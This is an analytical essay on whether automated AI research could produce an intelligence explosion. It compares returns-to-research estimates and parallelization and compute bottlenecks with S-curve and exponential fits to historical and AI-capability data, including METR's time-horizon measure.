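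OpenAI also uses ideas from academic research, where staff and computing power probably grow more slowly. Including academia would lower the growth of effort and raise the ratio. But computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and some software improvements work well only at large scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains in big training runs and much smaller ones in small runs. Past data would therefore overstate what better software can do with a fixed number of chips. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training stage, and including them would raise the ratio.

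The same paper uses Ho and Whitfill's estimates to work out a timetable in which the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76 percent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as it is today, if nothing else slows it.

The calculation uses average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, but λ is supposed to represent duplicated work, which would make progress less than twice as fast. The timetable also depends on λ itself, not just on the ratio λ/β. If the ratio stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17 when λ is 1, and about 44 months when λ is 0.5. We can estimate the ratio from steady growth in the past, but not λ, so even a perfect estimate of the ratio would leave the timing uncertain.

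*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that software must improve alone. In its model, research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, and a larger economy pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the effect of ideas getting harder to find. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere led to a mathematical singularity within six years.

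Several feedback loops can accelerate together even when none of them would do so alone. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* judges the odds that each could sustain acceleration by itself to be roughly 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. The loops it considers most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest.

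The estimates are less independent than they appear. Ho worked on both the 2024 survey and the 2025 estimates, and Davidson worked on both the 2025 study and the 2026 network model. The estimates are best read as a few analyses of the same scarce data, and together they indicate that λ/β for AI software is probably somewhere near 1.

### How many researchers can work at once?

Jones's equation puts no limit on how many researchers can work usefully at the same time, so enough of them can produce any amount of progress in ten minutes, whatever the value of λ. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this implausible. A factory's engineers have to identify, install and test one improvement before they can start on the next, and a larger team cannot eliminate all of that waiting.

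Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let people or machines divide up research and combine the results. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a production line at once and software that coordinates a team of AI systems. If these tools improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, his model gives the same result as Jones's equation. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology itself, growth still explodes, but less quickly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate forever.

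AI systems have some advantages as researchers, since copies of a system start with the same knowledge and can share code and records of experiments without years of training. But copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

This matters for the estimates of λ/β, which come from a period when the number of researchers grew much more slowly than it would after automation. In Trammell's model, a ratio below 1 still rules out an explosion at fixed inputs, but a ratio above 1 no longer guarantees one. The outcome also depends on how fast parallelization technology improves, which hardly anyone has tried to measure. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI systems the same research problem for a fixed time, to see at what size extra members stop helping.

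### Can researchers replace computing power?

Better software can multiply AI researchers without adding a single chip for their experiments.

Whitfill and Wu replace L in Jones's equation with a combination of research labour and computing power for experiments. What matters is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which shows how easily one input can take the place of the other. Researchers with little computing power might choose their experiments more carefully or test ideas on small models. If that works well, σ is high. If every good idea needs a large test, σ is low. With computing power fixed, progress accelerates under these conditions:

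| σ | Relation between researchers and computing power | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Researchers can largely replace computing power | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | Computing power has a fixed weight γ in research effort | (1 − γ)·λ > β |
| Below 1 | Computing power sets a limit on research effort | β < 0, so ideas must get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, since human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI.

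The estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Based on how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages, σ is 2.58, which makes an explosion possible. When computing power is instead measured by the number of experiments it could run at the size of the company's largest models, the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

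The two estimates disagree because they use different prices for computing, which moved in opposite directions relative to wages. The price of a calculation fell sharply, and companies spent a larger share of their money on computing, as one would expect if computing could replace staff. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of an experiment at their scale rose. By that measure, companies spent a larger share on computing as it became more expensive, which makes sense only if they could not do without it.

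Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one-third of the computing power used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong because of it. The first estimate depends on how they calculated the price of computing. When they used a different method, σ fell to 0.89, below the critical value of 1, although they describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar.

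A σ below 1 still leaves room for a large acceleration. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a formula that corresponds to a σ of 0.83. With an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers and today's computing power, software would improve about 30 times as fast as now. If labour and computing power have equal weight, the same formula gives these limits:

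| σ | Maximum speed-up from unlimited researchers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.89 | About 300 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

A small error in σ near 1 changes the limit enormously. Once research effort reaches its limit, it behaves like a constant number of researchers in Jones's equation, and growth slows as ideas become harder to find. By then, software could already have made as much progress as it would have made in many years at the old pace.

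Better software might also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If it does so as fast as it multiplies AI researchers, both inputs grow together, and the condition for acceleration is again λ > β, even if neither input can replace the other. But the same improvements also let companies train more powerful models. Whitfill and Wu argue that if experiments have to scale up with those models, the number of useful experiments stays the same.

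The answer then depends on whether small experiments can predict what works at large scale. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much the budget affects their discoveries, and testing whether improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones. These experiments would be more informative than another estimate from company accounts, but only organizations with a great many chips could test the largest scales.

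Until someone does this, σ = 1 is a reasonable middle case. Ho and Whitfill show that in that case, with two-thirds of the weight on computing power, only a third of λ/β counts towards acceleration. Their central estimates fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, well below what an explosion would require.

### When researchers need data or people

A shortage of training data could also slow progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also be unable to write useful examples for systems that are more capable than they are.

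Practice tasks with checkable answers help avoid both problems in mathematics and programming. They also work fairly well for AI research, because a system can change a training procedure and measure the result. They work less well for biology, where checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. A shortage of data might therefore hold back other abilities while doing little to slow AI research. But if most past improvements in software came from better data, as Ho and Whitfill think possible, an explosion from better algorithms alone is less likely.

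Some research tasks may still need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks, where doing more of one cannot easily make up for doing less of another. A more efficient AI system does more of the tasks it can already do, while a more capable one takes over tasks that only humans could do before. Efficiency gains alone eventually add little to overall progress, because the tasks that still need humans limit it. As AI becomes more capable, the same number of people can concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises that limit. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, so it shows when machines could replace human researchers but not whether they would have enough chips.

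### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad uses many of these difficulties in a philosophical argument against the idea that machines will quickly make themselves far more intelligent than people. He grants that the general intelligence of machines may approach ours, but disputes that it would then grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude. He calls this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four reasons to doubt it: ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, physical resources are limited, and intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

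Thorstad argues that the best-known defences do not meet this burden. He objects that Chalmers's example of Turing comes from a time when the easy discoveries were still available. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, assumed that computers had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant design effort. On that assumption, if an AI system then supplied design effort in proportion to its intelligence, intelligence would become infinite in 18 months. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, since research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold.

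He is right about the history, but correcting for it changes Bostrom's result only slightly. Constant effort means that β is zero, which gives an exponent r of 2 when λ is 1, while the record for chips gives a β of about 0.19 and an exponent of about 1.8. Growth still becomes infinite at a finite date, but takes about a quarter longer to do so. The increasing difficulty of finding ideas can therefore prevent an explosion only if it rises faster than research effort.

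Thorstad's argument that intelligence lags behind computing power is a stronger objection. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, and he doubts anyone would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. He also notes that Thompson and colleagues found only linear gains.

A defender can answer that machine intelligence need not grow as fast as computing power. Judging by the history of chips, each doubling of computing power has to increase useful research effort by only about 14 percent to offset the growing difficulty of research. Even if machines become no more intelligent, doubling the computing power allows twice as many to run. But this answer works only if the machines are already good researchers. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak early language model, would arguably have little effect on the world. The answer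 also assumes that the copies can work in parallel, so Trammell's problem applies here too.

Davidson and colleagues address bottlenecks most directly. In their model, explosive growth is possible even if some tasks are hard to automate, provided machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. The model does not establish whether machines will do so, and there are few data on which tasks will be hardest to automate.

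Thorstad also suggests that some algorithms may already be close to the best possible. Eth and Davidson cite a study that found mixed progress over several decades in algorithms for very large problems. Nearly half of the types had hardly become more efficient, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. Language models have so far improved more like the fast group, but the slow group shows that research on an algorithm can stop producing gains.

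Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence is harder to assess, because it depends on which claim is meant. He doubts that growth will carry machines as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice. The thirtyfold improvement in Eth and Davidson's slowing example is a much smaller claim and requires no acceleration. Someone could share all of Thorstad's doubts about the larger claim and still expect several years' worth of progress in a single year.

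Thorstad's best point on the larger claim is that growth at one stage is weak evidence about growth much later. This applies to the estimates of λ/β as much as to the example of Turing. The ratio for chips was high on average over about 21 doublings, so favourable returns can last a long time, but chip companies kept adding people, money and equipment throughout. A software explosion would have to keep λ above β with a fixed stock of chips, and nobody has data on research under those conditions.

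## Could the curve be the early part of an S-curve?

Growth can also slow down because it approaches a ceiling, as a colony of bacteria does when it fills its dish. The usual model for this is logistic growth, which looks exponential at first and then levels off in an S-shaped curve. If K is the ceiling, the equation is

dI/dt = kI·(1 − I/K)

While I is a tiny fraction of the ceiling K, the logistic equation dI/dt = kI(1 − I/K) is almost the same as dI/dt = kI. I grows fastest when it reaches half the ceiling, and then its growth slows towards zero. Sandberg applies the equation to knowledge. If there are only finitely many useful facts about nature, new ones become harder to find as people discover more of them.

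The solution is

I = K / (1 + (K/I₀ − 1)·e^(−kt))

The table compares an exponential that starts at 1 and doubles every two years with an S-curve that starts at the same value and growth rate but has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Years | Exponential | Logistic | Logistic as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 percent |
| 6 | 8 | 7.9 | 0.8 percent |
| 12 | 64 | 60 | 6 percent |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 51 percent |
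| 30 | 32,768 | 970 | 97 percent |

In the first twelve years the quantity grows sixtyfold, and the exponential and the S-curve stay within 6 percent of each other. By year 20 the exponential is twice as high as the S-curve, and by year 30 it is 34 times as high.

### Estimating the ceiling from early data

Three exact measurements at equal intervals are enough to calculate the ceiling of a logistic curve. Suppose a forecaster takes three measurements from the curve above and gets only the last one slightly wrong.

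| Error in the last measurement | Estimated ceiling from years 0, 6 and 12 | Estimated ceiling from years 0, 10 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent too low | 467 | 900 |
| 2 percent too low | 693 | 959 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 percent too high | 1,741 | 1,043 |
| 5 percent too high | No ceiling | 1,111 |

With only early data, a 5 percent error in a single number can halve the estimated ceiling or remove it altogether. Once the data extend past the midpoint, the same error changes the estimate by about a tenth. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* attributes the problem to the equation, in which the ceiling has almost no effect during the early phase. It recommends asking what produces the curve instead of looking for the best-fitting logistic. For example, the number of households with a telephone cannot exceed the number of households, which a forecaster can know before the curve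 bends.

The physicist and business consultant Theodore Modis argues in *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011) that every exponential in a real growth process is part of an S-curve. He places the "knee" of the exponential, where growth begins to look explosive, at no more than about 13 percent of the curve's ceiling. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he concludes that growth can continue for only about one more order of magnitude after Kurzweil's knee.

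Modis is probably right that no real exponential lasts forever, but his estimate of the remaining growth doesn't follow. An exponential has no knee, and 13 percent of the ceiling is only roughly where an S-curve visibly departs from an exponential. If nobody can see a departure yet, the quantity is probably below 13 percent of its ceiling and can grow at least another eightfold, possibly a millionfold.

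### Modis, Kurzweil and the milestones

Modis's main evidence for a ceiling comes from a history of the universe in 28 milestones. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he set out to measure the growth of complexity, which has no agreed definition or unit. He had begun with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, but critics said the choice could be biased. He therefore collected thirteen lists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, timelines from the American Museum of Natural History and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, a list by the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer, and one of his own. Their 302 dates fell into clusters, and he treated each cluster as one milestone.

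He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all the milestones were equally important, which gives

complexity added = constant / years until the next milestone

The result therefore depends only on the dates. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) applies the same rule to a shorter list, in which 28 years separate the Internet from AI and 400,000 years separate the domestication of fire from spoken language. By this rule, the Internet added about 14,000 times as much complexity as fire.

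In 2002 Modis fitted an exponential curve and a logistic curve to the complexity added by each milestone, using the milestone's sequence number in place of its date. On the exponential curve, each gap between milestones is 47 percent as long as the one before. On the logistic curve, complexity grows fastest around 1990, and later gaps get longer. He reported a confidence level of 70 percent for the logistic and 30 percent for the exponential. Each level is the chance that random errors alone would produce a fit at least that bad, not the probability that the curve is right, so 30 percent is no reason to reject the exponential.

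A direct comparison favours the logistic more strongly, since one extra parameter reduces the measure of misfit from 28.3 to 20.2. But this result depends on the margins of error for the latest milestones, where the two curves separate, and Modis assigned those margins arbitrarily. The bend comes largely from the last two gaps, which are about 50 years between modern physics and the milestone that combines nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor, and another 45 years before the Internet. Modis had to supply these milestones himself, because only Sagan's list, of the twelve outside lists, covered the twentieth century, and he thought it too coarse there.

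Kurzweil used the same material to argue for acceleration. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) says that graphs in the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* rest on his own milestone data. He objected that some of the lists were not independent and that one contained his own guesses. The objection is fair, but it also applies to Modis's fit, since he had acknowledged that the other twelve lists influenced his own. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* accepts that the milestones could be either the first half of a logistic curve or a sequence leading to a singularity.

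Coren's 13 events can also be interpreted in two ways. Coren saw a line converging on 2135, while Modis fitted a logistic curve to them, called the result excellent, and found that growth had peaked around 1860.

#### Do people remember recent events better?

People may also list more events from recent times simply because they know more about them. Suppose important events happen at a constant rate, but the chance that someone lists an event is inversely proportional to its age. The list will then contain as many events from 10 to 100 years ago as from 100 to 1,000 years ago. The gaps between events will seem to shrink towards the present, and a list compiled in 1500 would have shown the same acceleration ending in 1500. Modis noticed a related distortion in Sagan's calendar, where the size of its time units seemed to determine which events Sagan included.

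Memory can also make progress seem to have slowed. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argues that his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw more progress than he has. She lived through the arrival of electric light, cars, airplanes, antibiotics and most vaccines, and an 80 percent fall in child mortality in industrialized countries. One reader replied that he had the same impression until he tried to list the changes since about 1957 and kept thinking of more. Each man chose how large a change had to be to count, so neither list can settle whether progress has accelerated.

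#### How the milestone forecasts turned out

Modis's exponential curve predicted that the gaps between milestones after the Internet would be 13.4 years, 6.3 years, 3 years and so on. In an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he counts three missed milestones, in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and takes this as evidence for a logistic curve. But his curve is exponential only as a function of the number of milestones. As a function of time it is hyperbolic, like the growth in *AI 2027*, where each doubling takes less time than the last, and all its remaining milestones would have come by about 2020. The missing milestones are evidence against a singularity around 2020, but not against ordinary exponential growth, which he did not test.

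His logistic curve did better. It predicted a gap of 38 years. Modis now dates the next milestone, AI, to 2023, which makes the gap 28 years, closer to 38 than to 13.4. However, 38 years was the shortest gap the curve allowed, so change continued to speed up for longer than he had expected. His new fit moves the peak from about 1990 to the early twenty-first century and puts the following milestone around 2050. Forecasters can revise the date of a peak as easily as Yakovenko and others revised the date of infinite population.

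Modis also offers a cause for the slowdown. In his fit, the yearly increase in world population peaked in 1997, and complexity follows it by 23 to 25 years, about the time a newborn needs to grow up and contribute. This is plausible if people are the source of new ideas, but it gives no reason to expect a slowdown if AI systems take over the research.

### A forecast of the world's data

Makarenko (2011), in *Phenomenological Model for Growth of Volumes Digital Data*, fitted both kinds of curve to the amount of digital data the world produces in a year. He had seven values, from 186 exabytes in 2006 to 2,502 in 2012, of which the last two were still forecasts. An exabyte is 10¹⁸ bytes, and a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes. With V in exabytes and T as the year, his curves are

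V = 44.4·e^(0.404·(T − 2002))

V = 13,202 / (1 + 391·e^(−0.451·(T − 2002)))

The exponential and logistic curves both have correlations above 0.999 with the data. Makarenko chose the logistic, partly because under the exponential, the number of bits produced each year would exceed the number of particles in the universe by 2342. His curve levels off at 13.2 zettabytes a year and reaches 90 percent of that by 2020. He justified the ceiling by assuming that people are the main producers and users of digital data, so its growth must slow as population growth does.

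For 2020, the exponential gives 64 zettabytes and the logistic about 12. The market research firm IDC, whose estimates Makarenko had used, later put the figure at 64.2 zettabytes. The exponential he rejected was therefore almost exactly right eight years after its last data point, and the world had produced nearly five times his supposed maximum. The argument about particles was correct but irrelevant to the years he was forecasting. For 2025, however, the exponential gives 480 zettabytes, whereas IDC was forecasting about 180. Growth may therefore have slowed, but at a level far above the maximum he had estimated from seven early values.

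### How much electricity does information need?

The energy that machines use to store and process information could impose a ceiling. Lahoz-Beltra (2014), in *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor*, starts from the basic exponential equation, with 1,000 exabytes on the Internet in 2013. "Noosphere" is an old term for the sphere of human thought, which he identifies with the Internet. He took the Internet's electricity use to be the output of 30 nuclear power plants, or 2 percent of the world's electricity. He predicted that by about 2062 it would need the output of 1,500 plants, or all of the world's electricity, and that the noosphere would then collapse.

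The forecast confuses growth rate with doubling time, and its electricity figures are also a problem. It gives 990 power plants for 2045 and 1,500 for 2062, a steady increase of 30 a year, but information in the model grows exponentially. If each byte always needed the same energy, electricity use would double every two years, as information does. It would rise fiftyfold in 11 years and take all the world's electricity by 2024.

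The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. Lahoz-Beltra's straight line would have reached 24 percent by then. His 2 percent also covered other information technology, but this explains only a small part of the difference.

His model leaves out efficiency. If information grows at the rate k while the energy per unit of information falls at the rate h, electricity use grows at k − h. Energy sets no limit if engineers improve efficiency as fast as information grows, but if they fall even slightly behind, electricity use still grows exponentially and reaches the limit later. The Agency expects data centres' share of the world's electricity to reach nearly 3 percent by 2030. If that share continued to double every six years, it would reach 100 percent by about 2060, close to Lahoz-Beltra's date,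 though for different reasons. Long before that, rising prices would presumably slow the construction of data centres or encourage people to build more power plants.

Lahoz-Beltra himself proposed a network that shrinks when electricity is scarce. He modelled it with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for predators and prey:

dE/dt = E·(k₁ − k₃N)

dN/dt = N·(k₃E − k₂)

E is the supply of electricity, which acts as the prey, and N is the size of the network. A large network uses up the supply and then shrinks, the supply recovers, and the network grows again. He calls the model a metaphor and does not fit it to data. He thought a different kind of computer, perhaps one that stores information in DNA, could avoid the collapse, so he saw the energy limit as a limit on existing technology.

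### Three waves of AI

AI has already gone through periods of rapid growth and disappointment, so a single S-curve fits its history poorly. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, add several together:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Each wave i has its own ceiling aᵢ, midpoint mᵢ and width wᵢ. The curve was fitted to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems between 1950 and 2023.

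| Wave | Midpoint | Ceiling, in systems |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1957 | 15 |
| Second | 1993 | 63 |
| Third | 2024 | 1,665 |

They conclude that AI is now developing at its fastest and that the current wave will level off between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a theoretical breakthrough. They consider a singularity unlikely in the foreseeable future. A separate fit to the number of AI preprints also puts the midpoint around 2024.

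The sum of S-curves fits far better than one exponential, and Jin and colleagues take this as strong evidence against exponential growth. But they also tried a log-periodic power law, a formula for growth that accelerates towards a critical date. On a standard score that penalizes extra parameters, the S-curves scored 168.6 and the power law 168.9, where lower is better. The S-curves predict a plateau and the power law predicts a crisis, but the scores are too close to give a reason to prefer either.

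The third wave's midpoint also lies beyond the last data point, so the data include no observations of the slowdown the fit predicts. When Jin and colleagues fitted separate curves to systems from academia, industry and collaborations between the two, the third-wave ceilings added up to 1,192 systems, nearly 30 percent fewer than in the fit for all systems. Systems from other organizations may account for some of the difference, but the ceiling is clearly uncertain.

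It is too early in late 2026 to check the forecast, because the number of new systems per year should still be within 10 percent of the fitted curve's peak. Even a clear decline would not mean that AI had stopped improving, because the count gives a program from 1957 the same weight as a language model from 2023. Companies could release fewer but much more capable systems.

### Can one S-curve follow another?

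Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns already allows for S-curves, because a new technology takes over from each exhausted one. The total can keep growing exponentially this way. If a new technology arrives every ten years with a ceiling ten times as high as the last, the total grows tenfold per decade, doubling about every three years. But if each ceiling is higher than the last by only a fixed amount, the total grows along a straight line, and if each new technology takes longer to arrive than the last, growth slows even with tenfold ceilings.

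Jin and colleagues' results fit Kurzweil's view well. The second wave's ceiling is about 4 times the first's, and its midpoint comes 36 years later. The third wave's ceiling is about 26 times the second's, and its midpoint comes 31 years after the second's. If this pattern continued, the waves' total would grow faster than exponentially. Three waves are too few to establish a pattern, but the data fit Kurzweil's view at least as well as they fit the conclusion that no singularity is coming soon.

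Modis also found seven S-curves within his longer history, from the formation of galaxies to modern science. He drew them by eye because the data were too scattered to fit. He and Kurzweil therefore agree that S-curves follow one another, but disagree about whether the sequence as a whole has an upper limit. Modis expects the next step to be downward.

The equations don't guarantee another S-curve. Kurzweil relies on the record of computing, in which each technology was followed by a successor, and on the incentive to look for one when progress slows. That incentive is real, since chip makers, as Nordmann points out, adopted Moore's law as their plan and spent vast sums to keep up with it. But funding a search doesn't guarantee that it will succeed, and Solomonoff admitted he had only faith that the necessary technologies existed.

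A forecaster can look for the technology that would succeed the current one, rather than assume that one will appear. Jin and colleagues found that each wave of AI started before the previous one had ended. If this is usual, the next technology should already exist in a small and inferior form when the current one begins to slow. A forecaster who can identify it has some evidence, besides past successions, that growth will continue.

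### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) describes a version of this succession in economic history. It fits two million years of estimated world output with three periods of exponential growth, or modes, each much faster than the last.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
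| Farming | 909 years | 246 times as fast |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times as fast |

Output grows by a factor of a few hundred in each mode before the next takes over. Unlike an S-curve, a mode needs no ceiling, since it can continue at its old rate and become unimportant because something else grows faster. Hanson found that farming replaced hunting, whereas industry and farming complemented each other, which made the industrial revolution a smoother transition.

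If the next mode is faster by a similar factor, the economy will double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson says his results "weakly" suggest such a mode within a century. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* quotes him as saying that this conclusion depends on taking the model seriously and on the next transition resembling earlier ones. There have been only two earlier transitions. His estimates also changed considerably in a short time. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message from 1998, he gave a doubling time of 15 years for the present mode and between one month and four years for the next. The later model's doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of more than 11 percent a year, so that model seems to treat the transition to industry as unfinished.

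The modes are a reason to be cautious about predicting a ceiling. Perfect records of the farming era would not have revealed the coming of industry, just as the population curve before 1700 did not. Roodman fitted a hyperbola to much the same history, and Modis fitted an S-curve to a longer one. The past record alone does not determine whether growth will level off, continue or jump to a faster rate.

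### How high is the ceiling?

Physics rules out endless exponential growth. Nothing travels faster than light, so the space a civilization can reach grows at most as the cube of time. Sandberg concludes that any growth limited by resources must eventually slow to a similar rate. The Bekenstein bound also limits how much information a region of space can hold for a given amount of energy. For an object of one kilogram and about one metre across, the limit is roughly 10⁴³ bits.

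Such limits are far off. At the growth rate that Hilbert and López measured, the world's total storage would take about 240 years from 2007 to reach the bound for that one kilogram. Engineers will surely meet lower limits in materials, heat or money first, but those depend on technology, so physics does not fix them in advance.

For a date of machine intelligence, the ceiling matters only in relation to the threshold. Suppose machine intelligence requires a level B, and growth is logistic with a ceiling K above B. Compared with an exponential that has the same early path and doubling time T, the logistic curve arrives late by

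delay = T·log₂(K / (K − B))

With a doubling time of 18 months, a ceiling ten times the threshold delays the date by less than three months, a ceiling twice the threshold delays it by 18 months, and a ceiling only 1 percent above the threshold delays it by ten years. If the ceiling is below the threshold, the curve never reaches the threshold.

According to Lahoz-Beltra, Modis expected computers to level off at about 10²⁵ operations per second, far below Kurzweil's long-range forecast of 10⁵⁰ or more. But 10²⁵ is still a billion times Kurzweil's estimate for the human brain, so an S-curve with that ceiling would delay brain-level hardware by less than a second compared with exponential growth.

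Machine ability depends on more than hardware, so it could level off much earlier than computing power does. But this would rule out superhuman machines only if ability levelled off at or below the human level. Chalmers thought this unlikely, and Ord expects a plateau only after a period of growth at the pace of machines. A critic who believes the limit is lower needs evidence about the limits of ability, which a curve fitted to data volumes, milestones or numbers of AI systems cannot provide.

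## What do measured AI capabilities show, and does the answer depend on the measure?

Evidence about how far machine ability can grow has to come from measurements of ability itself. Researchers now have several such measurements, some going back to 2019. They give AI systems tasks and record how many the systems complete. To draw a growth curve from these results, they also have to choose a scale, and the shape of the curve depends on that choice.

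### One record, three curves

Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen linearly, which fits Kurzweil's remark that exponential growth in computing had brought only linear gains in chess. But the programs' strength has grown exponentially. As Ord explains, an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, a more basic quantity, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other.

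Suppose a program gains 400 rating points every decade and keeps playing the same opponent. Ignoring draws, its record looks like this:

| Year | Rating compared with the opponent | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 0.01 | 1 percent |
| 10 | −400 | 0.1 | 9 percent |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 50 percent |
| 30 | +400 | 10 | 91 percent |
| 40 | +800 | 100 | 99 percent |

The rating rises along a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and the share of games won follows an S-curve. After 30 years the rating is still rising at the same rate, but someone who saw only the share of games won might think that chess programs were reaching their limit.

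If a quantity becomes infinite at some date, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date. Ord concludes that a forecaster can ask whether a singularity lies ahead without first choosing between the two scales. Whether growth is faster than exponential does depend on the scale, because the logarithm of a double exponential is only an ordinary exponential. The singularity result also holds only for measures that grow without limit together. It doesn't carry over from the odds of winning a game to the share of games won, because the share can't exceed 100 percent even if the odds grow without limit.

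### Reaching infinity by mastering a task

Some measures can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to describe how long a machine runs before it makes a mistake. If mistakes occur at random at a steady rate, it is related to reliability as follows:

| One-hour tasks completed without a mistake | Mean time between failures |
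|---|---|
| 90 percent | 9.5 hours |
| 99 percent | 99.5 hours |
| 99.9 percent | About 1,000 hours |
| 100 percent | Infinite |

If an AI system went from 99.9 percent to perfect reliability, its time between failures would become infinite, while its reliability would rise by a tenth of a percentage point. Ord compares this infinity to the one that Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained at the hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that it came from his choice of coordinates. Likewise, a system with an infinite time between failures has mastered a certain kind of task, but may still be unable to learn from experience or have an original idea.

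### METR's time horizon

The most widely cited measure of AI progress is the time horizon used by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a system succeeds half the time, and it resembles the mean time between failures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

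METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and for most tasks it uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI system then attempts every task six times. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, the last step is to fit a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. The curve can be written as

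p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, p is one half, so H is the horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, and an AI system usually finishes much faster. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, and reliability varies from task to task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR adds that the people it timed were new to the task, as a freelancer would be, and that its tasks are tidier than most real work because a computer can check the answers.

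The doubling time depends strongly on where the series begins. METR (2026) published these figures in January, when it replaced its first set of tasks with a larger one:

| Models included | Doubling time, first tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Time for a thousandfold increase, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 5.4 years |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 3.6 years |
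| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 2.4 years |

With either set of tasks, a later start gives a shorter doubling time, as faster-than-exponential growth would. A single change of pace around 2024 would produce the same pattern. The choice of tasks also affects the doubling time. The revision cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR calculated these figures before it corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, but the correction seems to have changed the trend very little. A chart on Poleg's website shows doubling times from METR's later fits of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

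METR fits an exponential because it matched the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That comparison used models released up to March 2025, so it does not cover the period in which acceleration is now disputed. METR rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown and because the curve's ceiling would depend on tiny differences in the data, which is also why early S-curves are so hard to extrapolate.

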